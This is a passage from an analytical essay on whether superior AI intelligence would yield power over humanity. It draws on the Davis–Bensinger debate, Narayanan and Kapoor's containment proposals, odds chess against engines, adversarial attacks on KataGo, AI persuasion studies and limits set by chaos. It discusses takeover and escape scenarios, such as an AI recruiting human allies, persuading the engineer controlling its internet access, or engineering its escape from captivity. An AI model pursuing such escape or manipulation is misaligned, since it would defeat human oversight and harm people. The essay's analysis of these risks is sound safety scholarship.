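The Spanish conquest shows that a small force far from home can defeat a much larger society. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because the winners didn't need better brains. They had ships, steel, guns and horses, and they benefited from smallpox and large numbers of local allies. An AI would have to acquire its own equivalents of most of these. Winning the allies is the closest parallel to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because turning existing rivalries into an army took skill, and an AI could try to do the same by talking to people.

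### Elephants, mice and omnipotence

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had criticised this way of thinking a decade earlier in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. Davis rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

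Davis also accuses Bostrom of assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". He says that in Bostrom's scenarios, superintelligence alone lets an AI outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people who don't want it to enslave or exterminate them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that "if you're smart enough you get to be God".

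In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), Rob Bensinger replied to the review that Bostrom never claims that intelligence produces omnipotence, and that the argument doesn't need it to. Human power has important limits, but humans still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans without being all-powerful.

This reply defends the argument for catastrophe against Davis's objection, but it gives up the claim that an efficient system gets whatever it wants. An AI that could defeat humanity might still fail at many other things it wanted, and an argument for human extinction doesn't require an AI to succeed at everything.

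Bensinger also thinks the animal kingdom is a poor guide to what AI could do. Bostrom's list of possible machine advantages includes faster hardware, perfect copying, shared memories and editable software. These would have been hard for evolution to produce, so it isn't surprising that elephants lack them. Bensinger also argues that if one random reshuffling of genes can produce an Einstein, deliberate engineering should be able to go much further. These are good reasons not to rely on Davis's elephant example, but they also weaken any argument that relies on chimpanzees.

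The two also disagree about speed. Davis says that running faster only saves time, because a slower machine can do anything that one ten times as fast can do if you wait ten times as long. Bensinger answers that saving time is what worries him. A community of AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day. Bensinger is surely right that speed matters in a conflict. A lawyer who finds the decisive precedent ten years after the verdict has lost. But he grants that thinking speed may not be the bottleneck. If a breakthrough required a massive particle accelerator, somebody would have to build it first, and the AI's activity would be easier for people to monitor.

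Davis and Bensinger both imagine a time traveller. Davis's is a genius from 2019 who arrives in a Neolithic village, where the villagers can kill him no matter how intelligent he is. Bensinger's goes back a thousand years and could conceivably reach dominant levels of wealth and power. Robert Long, who interviewed Davis, recalled a similar story in which the traveller succeeds just by knowing things that the Romans didn't. AI Impacts corrected him in a footnote, noting that Bensinger's traveller can take along all the 21st-century knowledge and technology he wants.

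Both stories are believable, and they hardly conflict, because neither traveller needs to be cleverer than the other. Davis's traveller arrives with only what is in his head, while the other might bring antibiotics, radios and many rifles. An AI that existed only on a company's servers would be more like Davis's traveller, though it would think much faster and people would be asking for its help all day. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether it could acquire the equipment before people became alarmed.

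### What did humans have that chimpanzees didn't?

Bensinger's reply relies on chimpanzees, so it matters why humans became so much more powerful than chimpanzees. If the reason was a somewhat better brain, an AI with a much better "brain" than ours might leave us as far behind as we left chimpanzees. But humans had such brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they had farms or cities. Most of the growth in human power came in the last few thousand years, when brains hardly changed but knowledge and tools accumulated.

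In the *Superintelligence* reading group, one participant asked why anyone should think that general intelligence was the key, rather than improvements that specifically helped people store and pass on information. Another said that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to a modern person with the internet. A third objected that Palaeolithic humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The second agreed that intelligence had made this possible, and said that stone tools, clothing and fire had let people live in new climates.

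These views are compatible if intelligence was necessary for culture and culture was necessary for most of the power. Chimpanzees had as much time as humans did but never built up a comparable stock of knowledge, so some mental difference must have mattered. Researchers disagree about which one. Terrence Deacon points to the ability to use symbols, Noam Chomsky emphasizes recursion (the ability to build phrases inside phrases), and Michael Tomasello points to the ability to share goals and intentions. On any of these theories, a fairly small mental difference led to an enormous difference in power, but it took a very long time and the cooperation of many people.

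The cultural explanation may favour the sceptics, but it also helps the other side. AI systems don't have to start culture from scratch, because they learn from a large share of what people have written down. If one copy of a system learns something, its developers can give that knowledge to every other copy. So if human power came from accumulating and sharing knowledge, machines may be especially good at doing the same.

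However, much of what culture has accumulated is physical or depends on other people: ports, power stations, contracts, the habit of obeying a court. An AI can read about these without controlling any of them. The comparison also breaks down because chimpanzees didn't design humans, supply their food or watch them for signs of disloyalty.

### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, generalize the point about tools in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say the debate should be about power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, humans are powerful because of their technology. Modern people can alter the planet's climate, so they are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, although their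 biology is almost the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely. They see the danger as having two steps, in which more capable systems gain more power and more powerful systems then escape human control. In their view, people who worry about superintelligence have given up hope of preventing the first step and hope instead to give powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power, by giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. In other words, they want to keep the system's option set small, so that C stays low however cleverly the system chooses.

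They also doubt that an AI could outdo people by much. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They argue that computers beat people at chess because fast calculation matters there, and that it matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the overall system. For some other tasks, they think that most of the remaining error is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

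If they are right about such tasks, H is already close to C. An AI could then be efficient at forecasting elections but barely better than a good human team. Both predictions are about measurable performance, so contests can test them.

Critics reply that if the relevant unit is always a person plus an AI, then every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person, and the claim that AI can't surpass the pair is true by construction. It would stay true even if the person contributed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. For these critics, control depends on which member of the pair makes the decisions.

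AI systems can also use tools, pay people and direct other AI systems, so whatever technology did for human power it may do for theirs. People also had to think of that technology before they could use it. The distinction between capability and power shows that a system can have one without the other, but not that this will be common, especially if companies make money by giving capable systems more access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they want regulation to add to the pressure. That seems reasonable for a system that makes obvious mistakes, but it's less reassuring for an efficient one, which might make few mistakes that its owners could notice and so might seem safe to trust with more access. They also leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs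 separate treatment, which is a large omission for anybody who wants to know what happens in a conflict.

### Do cleverer people get more of what they want?

Differences between people seem to support the sceptics. Patel (2026) observes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Most people mean something else by intelligence, and they wouldn't expect the cleverest person in a country to be running it. A ruler's power consists largely of other people's willingness to obey.

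The data on money are better than the data on political power. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the scores of about 59,000 Swedish men on an army conscription test of cognitive ability, taken at 18 or 19, with their wages at ages 35 to 45. Across most of the range, men who earned more had clearly scored higher. But above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is better than roughly five people in six. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the average for the top 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023). Fortune (2023) reports that the researchers think family resources or luck are more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

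The result has not held up in neighbouring countries. Terviö's preliminary draft *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) made the same comparison with Finnish army tests and earnings at the same ages. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish graph looks much like the Swedish one, but in the top tenth, scores rise faster instead of levelling off. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile on the test, those at the 90th averaged the 68th, and the top 1% averaged the 80th. Terviö couldn't explain why Sweden was different.

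He and two colleagues, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, then added Norway in *Steeper at the Top* (2024), using records for more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores. The results were very similar in Norway and Finland, so the Swedish plateau can't be a general law about ability and success.

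Cognitive ability helps people earn more, but even in Finland a test score is a poor guide to how much a particular man will earn. Terviö found that about a quarter of the men near the 10th percentile of earnings had scored higher than a typical man at the 80th.

A much larger gap in ability could matter far more than the gaps in these studies, because almost any cause looks weak when it hardly varies. Engine power explains little about who wins a Formula One race because all the cars have similar engines, but an ordinary family car would have no chance. The men in these studies had the same kind of brain and the same 24 hours in a day, and they competed with people much like themselves. None of them thought 10,000 times faster than his colleagues or had a thousand copies of himself. The Swedish scores were also on a nine-point scale whose top category is meant to contain about 4% of men,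 so the test can't distinguish bright men from those who are one in a million.

The studies also measured something much narrower than getting what one wants. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the Swedish research covered only men and only cognitive skills. Wages are a poor measure of success for somebody who wants to be a priest or to have his afternoons free. The men also earned those wages in an economy where courts and police stop clever people from taking what they want. An AI with a much larger lead might get around those institutions, or they might hold it back too, and we can't learn which from the earnings of conscripts.

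## What do measured contests between machines and people show?

Chess is better than the labour market for studying the effect of a very large lead in ability. The best programs are rated hundreds of points above the strongest human player and more than two thousand above a casual one. Chess also lets people vary skill and starting position separately. Strong players have long given weaker ones odds by starting with some of their own pieces missing, so we can test how many pieces a superhuman program can give up before people start to beat it.

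### An amateur with an extra queen

On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent should score about ten times as much. In 2023 an amateur rated about 1100 tried various handicaps against the program Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating is 3549. With equal pieces, under the Elo formula, such a player should score about one point for every 1.3 million the program scores.

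Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops it lost about half the time, but it played only a handful of those games. Without a rook it lost once in roughly 50 games, and without a knight it never lost.

The amateur's method was to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), the amateur's full army is worth 39 points and the machine's army, without its queen, is worth 30. If the two sides exchange all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18. The amateur then has 50% more material than the machine, and the machine has fewer pieces to set traps with.

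The rook games show that the point count is only a rough guide. A rook is worth just one point less than two bishops, but it sits in the corner for most of the opening. Until the rook came into play, the amateur was in effect facing Stockfish on equal terms. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

Stockfish doesn't reliably beat an 1100-rated player when it starts without its queen. This is a counterexample to the reasoning people sometimes use to argue that there is no point in discussing how humanity might fight a superintelligence, which is that you can't expect to beat a superior opponent.

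Critics objected that Stockfish's developers had never prepared it to start a game without its queen, which never happens in its own games, so the amateur could play more or less normal chess while the machine could not. Others answered that Stockfish does consider positions with a missing queen in its calculations, even if it never plays them on the board.

I think the objection is right, for a slightly different reason. A normal chess program looks for the move that works best against strong replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against strong replies, so its search gives it little basis for choosing the moves a person would find difficult. Any chess teacher could have suggested a better strategy, which is to keep the pieces on the board, complicate the position as much as possible, and wait for the amateur to make a mistake. Stockfish is therefore inefficient at odds chess,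 however good it is at ordinary chess. The experiment shows that a vastly stronger player can lose if the handicap is big enough, but it's a poor guide to how big the handicap must be against an efficient player.

### A grandmaster with an extra knight

The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon had already played a more serious match with a smaller handicap. In April 2020 he played six rapid games against Komodo, then the world computer champion, which started each game without a knight. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he was about 900 rating points weaker, a gap at which the stronger side would normally score 99.5 points out of 100. He won the match 5–1.

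He blundered the extra piece back in the first game and lost badly to Komodo. After that he exchanged queens as early as he could, even if he lost a pawn by doing so. On the second day he chose an opening that blocks the centre with pawns, which left Komodo few chances for tactics. He concluded that his best strategy was to simplify the position almost no matter what, even when another move was stronger.

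Most experts had predicted the result badly. Three-quarters of the people who answered a survey before the match expected an overwhelming win for the engine. *Komodo vs Smerdon* lists eight strong grandmasters who expected a crushing win for Komodo, two of whom thought Smerdon wouldn't manage even a draw. Others expected a crushing win for Smerdon, and hardly anyone expected a close match. Smerdon suspects that people find it hard to weigh two huge and opposite advantages against each other, so they focus on whichever comes to mind first and ignore the other. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, made one of the few good forecasts, predicting that Smerdon would win 4–2.

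The same habit probably affects arguments about AI. People find either a superintelligence's victory or its defeat obvious, depending on whether they think mostly about how clever it would be or about who owns the power stations.

### Engines that learned to play from behind

Engines got better at odds chess when programmers began building them for it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023, even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds. Volunteers built the new bots by adapting Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained separate neural networks for games with missing pieces and changed how the engine searches.

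The earlier problem came from how Leela searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that have turned out well so far for the side playing them. The longer it searches, the more its choice depends on the opponent replying well. Joshi measured the effect at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The engine won 23% of its games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800, and only 25% at 20,000. Searching beyond a certain point made it worse because it was increasingly choosing moves suited to an opponent who never made mistakes.

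Joshi's alternative limits the search only for the opponent's moves. When it is the opponent's turn in the tree, the engine searches normally up to a small limit and then freezes the share of the search that each reply has received. From then on, it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however bad they turn out to be, while it continues to improve its own moves. This lets the engine search deeper for ways to exploit the simulated opponent's shallow search. With this method, the win rates at the same three levels of search were 37%, 58% and 82%.

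A plan's chance of success, V, depends on the opponent. Against perfect play, the best available chance at queen odds is presumably close to zero, and no amount of skill would raise it. Against a human with three minutes on the clock, the best available chance is much higher, and the older engines fell far short of it.

The bots' results against people soon far surpassed the 2020 match. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, played 16 blitz games against a Leela bot that started each one without a knight. He lost by "a 14-2 margin", The Spectator reported. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost thirteen, with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move. Other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win.

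About two months later Nakamura tried again with an extra rook. He expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but he lost 9.5–4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

Blitz suits computers, so the longer games are more informative. On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela bots at the classical pace, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move and prize money for wins and draws. Most of the games were at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the bot won 18 of those 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating was therefore 2321, meaning that a player with that rating should have scored about half the points against the bot at those odds. The bot played at blitz speed on one home computer, with up to a dozen games going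 at once.

Humans had to play extremely accurately to win. Kaufman checked the games with Stockfish and found that nobody had won with an accuracy below 97%, and that some players had lost with more than 90%. Leela tended to overcome its disadvantage gradually. It kept the position complicated until its opponent made one serious mistake, then won as the opponent made a series of smaller ones.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the newest results, from a public challenge in March 2026. A bot played without its queen against opponents missing one knight, and the project offered $300 to the first titled player to beat it over a run of blitz games. At three minutes per player with no extra time, the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games. The organisers then added a second per move. Even then, several grandmasters failed and only one player, the American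 grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead. He won 20–14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

The project has published estimates of how strong a person must be to score 50%:

| What Leela gives up | Pace | Human rating needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Two knights | Classical | About 2000 |
| Rook | Classical | About 2400 |
| Knight | Classical | About 2600 |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz, 3 minutes plus 1 second | About 2580 |
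| Queen | Blitz | Close to international master level (about 2400) |

These figures need some caution. The project reports its own results, and Kaufman, who wrote most of the reports, also chooses the networks, tunes the settings and runs the bots at home. The games are public, so anyone can check the scores, but the estimates go beyond those scores. The estimate of 2400 for classical games at rook odds is higher than Leela's overall performance of 2321 in Jerusalem, but close to its performance of 2417 in the 17 games against stronger players. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, and fast-improving juniors are often better than their ratings, so Leela may have performed better than these numbers indicate.

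Even less evidence supports the estimated break-even rating of 2600 for knight odds in classical games. Leela played two such games in Jerusalem and won both, one of them against the highest-rated player there. Kaufman takes that win as confirmation of his estimate, but one game is weak evidence. An earlier version had played a longer match against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated a little under 2500. With an hour each and an extra knight, Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. That puts the break-even rating for that version somewhat below 2500, so the estimate of 2600 assumes that later upgrades made the bot considerably stronger.

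### How big a head start is enough?

The odds games are evidence against the claim that superior play wins from any position. The project's own estimates imply that a grandmaster rated above 2600 should outscore Leela when given an extra knight and plenty of time. A much weaker player could do so with an extra queen and plenty of time. Almost anyone who knows the rules well could beat Leela, or any future engine, if it started with only its king and a few pawns.

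However, people have repeatedly underestimated how large the handicap had to be. For decades almost everyone would have said that a master with an extra rook was sure to beat any computer in a slow game. Kaufman says that when the project began, reaching the current strength within two years would have sounded crazy. According to the forum post *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, one of the bots was at first expected to hold its own when giving a knight to players rated about 2400 on the website Lichess. By mid-2025 it was beating them decisively after giving up two knights.

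The project's earlier estimates also show how quickly the bot improved. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the bot's strength at knight odds to be about 2630 in rapid games, where each player has at least five minutes. Less than two years later, the project claimed nearly the same level for games that give the human an hour and a half. The improvement came mostly from better networks and a better model of the opponent, with some help from faster hardware.

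Each contest measured one program at one stage of its development, so it would be unwise to infer from the 2020 match that knight odds are enough for a human to win, or from the 2026 challenge that queen-for-knight odds are not. Today's best bots may still play well below the highest possible level. But people can also overrate engines, as most of the experts did in 2020.

Time matters about as much as material. At rook odds in blitz, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average blitz rating of 2714. Yet the project's developers think an ordinary international master could break even at the same odds in a classical game. Kaufman estimates that the slower pace is worth about 600 Elo points to the humans. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine, which used little of the extra time, but it fits what the developers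 have said from the start, that extra time helps the player with more pieces more than the player with more skill.

If something similar holds outside chess, people would have better chances in a conflict that they could slow down. They would also want to keep it simple, as Smerdon did. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had predicted that Komodo would win every game against Smerdon, makes the same point from the perspective of the side with fewer pieces. He thinks creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds games than playing the best moves, and that the side with fewer pieces must often accept an even worse position to get chances to win.

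Chess results don't show how much humanity's ownership of nearly everything physical would help it against an AI. Nobody knows whether that advantage is comparable to an extra knight or three extra queens, especially in a conflict without rules.

### Superhuman and still predictably wrong

The odds bots are superhuman at what they do, but people can still point out mistakes in their play. Leela's settings treat every opponent as good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly, it often lets its opponent draw by repeating moves, even if it would probably win by playing on. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and lose more often. This is one reason Leela performed better in Jerusalem against titled players than against the whole field. Someone who knew the opponents' ratings could have identified the draws it should avoid.

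The Spectator also describes an example from ordinary chess. In an April 2025 game against Leela, Stockfish evaluated its position as a practically certain win. Leela gave up its queen and set up a fortress, a closed position that the attacker can't break into. People can easily see that the fortress holds, but Stockfish moved its pieces around for dozens of moves without finding a way through. It still won the match as a whole. If an ordinary spectator can tell that Stockfish's estimate is too high, Stockfish isn't epistemically efficient in that position. Yudkowsky had placed chess programs at around that level of efficiency nine years earlier.

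The most dramatic cases come from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far above the human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a program, which started from random play, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The program learned only from its own moves, but when planning ahead it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The first resulting program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. Training the program took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train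 KataGo. The researchers then patched the weakness and started again.

The second program lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. With more search KataGo lost less often, but it still lost 82% of games at a million positions per move and 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

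The attacking program beats KataGo, yet it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. KataGo would easily beat those same amateurs.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the project. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat almost any opponent. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other superhuman Go programs vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

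This handicap result is almost the reverse of the chess experiments, where the stronger player lost because it had too few pieces. Here the program was more skilled by any ordinary measure and had a huge material advantage, but it lost to a person who knew one of its weaknesses.

#### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different version of the attack, the program got its win rate back up to 47% at 4,096 positions per move.

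Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the KataGo developers' own, after another year of training. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and another beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games when it searched 65,536. A third attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbid it to take one back. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched less deeply.

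For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn over nine rounds, each to beat the latest version of the other. The final KataGo reliably beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. People can hardly tell the new attacks from the old ones and find them no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to counter each variation separately, without learning what they have in common.

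The third defence was to replace the type of neural network, because networks that process the board in small overlapping patches might be bad at recognising large rings. The researchers trained a vision transformer, a design without that restriction, to play at a professional level, and the ring attack beat it too. They now suspect the training method, since a program that only plays against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weakness.

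Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't commit. That is close to what efficiency requires within Go, and none of their programs achieved it. So KataGo is not efficient relative to humanity, even within Go. Its defeats show that a record of beating everybody is weak evidence of efficiency, not that an efficient system can fail. KataGo was public for years, and professionals studied with it daily, before anyone found the ring attack. A system could look efficient for a long time only because nobody had looked for its weaknesses in the right way.

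Finding the exploit also required unlimited practice against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats. Developers can practise this way against an AI system before they release it, but people couldn't count on doing so in the middle of a conflict, and a system that detected the trick might adapt after the first loss. Humans have blind spots too, and an AI that can practise on millions of people may find human equivalents of the ring attack.

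### When the other person has to agree

Persuasion is the obvious place to look for such contests. It differs importantly from chess and Go because an argument, unlike a capture, achieves nothing unless the other person accepts it.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

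This result seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about persuasion, although they meant persuading people to act against their own interests, and someone who chooses to donate isn't clearly doing that. It is still a reason to doubt that human experts are already close to the limit of persuasion.

A machine can be three times as good as an expert and still fail most of the time. Suppose an expert canvasser gets a donation from 4 people in 100. A machine that did three times as well would get one from 12. With that success rate, an AI would probably fail if it needed the consent of one particular person, such as the engineer who controls its access to the internet. If any one of 20 such people would do, and their decisions were independent, its chance would be about 92%. The value of a lead in persuasion therefore depends heavily on how many people can say yes, and on whether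 one refusal makes the others more wary.

### How far today's systems are from efficiency

A system isn't efficient relative to humanity if people can reliably improve on its choices in even one domain, and the newest general-purpose systems still have such domains. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system between four and eight hours.

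## Which limits remain however well a system thinks?

Future AI systems may stop making the mistakes that people can still spot in today's systems, but even a system that made none of them would have limited evidence, computing power and time. These limits can lower C, the chance of success of the best available plan. They can also keep a very capable system from finding that plan.

### Forecasts of chaotic systems

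A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Suppose someone measures its state with a small error δ, which then grows at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is about δ × e^(λt). If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size Δ, it stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments make δ smaller, but T grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. A thousandfold gain in precision therefore lengthens the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Another thousandfold gain adds the same amount, though it is presumably much harder to achieve.

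*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, describes a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Two balls that hit a disc at slightly different points leave at slightly different angles, so the distance between their paths grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If that distance starts at the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum uncertainty rules out a much more precise launch. An initial error a thousand times larger would reach 2.4 cm after about eight bounces, so a thousandfold gain in precision extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

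Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude from cases like this that some skills have a low ceiling even for a mind with unlimited computing power. They think predicting some human behaviour is one of them. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a typical 1/λ of less than a second for this kind of chaos. By the formula, measuring such a network a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than seven seconds.

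Chaos counts against one kind of story about AI, in which a captive system makes an odd remark to its keeper and so starts a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends in its escape. Sooner or later the chain would pass through something chaotic, and the system could no longer predict where it led. But AI Impacts grants that few people's worries depend on such stories. A lot of human behaviour is also easy to predict without knowing what any neuron will do. For example, a swindler can be fairly sure that some lonely people will answer a friendly message.

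The weather may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. In the formula, enough precision can extend a forecast as far as you like. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why the meteorologist Edward Lorenz doubted that this was true of the atmosphere. Errors in forecasting a large storm double every three days or so, but errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. If a weather model is reliable for seven days, and each halving of its grid spacing reveals smaller features whose errors grow twice as fast, then the first halving adds three and a half days and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Even endless halving would extend the forecast to only 14 days in total. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow impose such a limit.

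Simulations with conventional weather models point to a similar figure. In these simulations, tiny errors spread to the largest weather patterns after about two weeks, according to Selz and Craig's *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). However, in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim obtained skilful predictions up to 33 days ahead from GraphCast, an AI weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions until the model reproduced weather that had already happened, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21% in a different AI model, compared with 86% at ten days in GraphCast, so part of the adjustment was evidently correcting GraphCast's own faults. Tiny errors also do not grow rapidly in AI weather models as they do in physics-based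 ones, which makes AI models a doubtful guide to how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than the limit in pinball, but no one has yet shown how to make skilful forecasts beyond it before the weather happens.

### Steering instead of predicting

An agent often doesn't need to predict what it can control. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, so it spends little time bouncing between the discs. Heninger mentions this in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* as a way of avoiding the chaos. In the LessWrong discussion, critics replied that controlling the ball this way refutes his claim about skill. One quoted the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another commenter listed ways to get a high score without playing well, such as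 opening the back of the machine, moving the ball with magnets or paying a professional to play.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans. People live with the same weather and unpredictable neighbours as every other animal, yet they have come to dominate the planet, and they were building roofs to keep out the rain long before they could forecast it.

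Chaos can even make control easier, because a small push in the right place can have a large effect. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated cyclone in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. Once an hour for 72 hours, their program chose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea, using only noisy measurements of the storm and forecasts one hour ahead. The storm weakened in five of six versions of the experiment, all but the one that allowed the fewest interventions. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas cooling the ocean required about 100,000 in an earlier study.

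Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone. The program removed roughly as much moisture as cutting evaporation by 25–50% would, and it had to keep moving to new patches of sea. From 1962, the American Project STORMFURY tried to weaken real hurricanes by seeding their clouds, but it never confirmed a reliable effect.

To control a system, an agent doesn't need a long forecast, but it does need frequent measurements and some way to act on them before the errors grow. The first critic on LessWrong describes speed, good predictions and powerful interventions as substitutes for one another. For example, the superheated plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple controllers can contain it because they react so quickly. They can do this only because they are wired to the magnets. An AI that could send only one message a day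 couldn't react in time, so it would have to rely on forecasts.

### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems are impossible for any computer to solve. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Many other problems are solvable in principle but seem to take far too long. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion trips, and each extra city multiplies the number.

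Clever methods avoid checking every trip. But for this problem and thousands of related ones, called NP-hard problems, nobody has found a method whose running time stays manageable on every large case. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. If the running time doubles with each extra city, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more cities in the same time. As with forecasting, a huge increase in resources brings only a small fixed gain.

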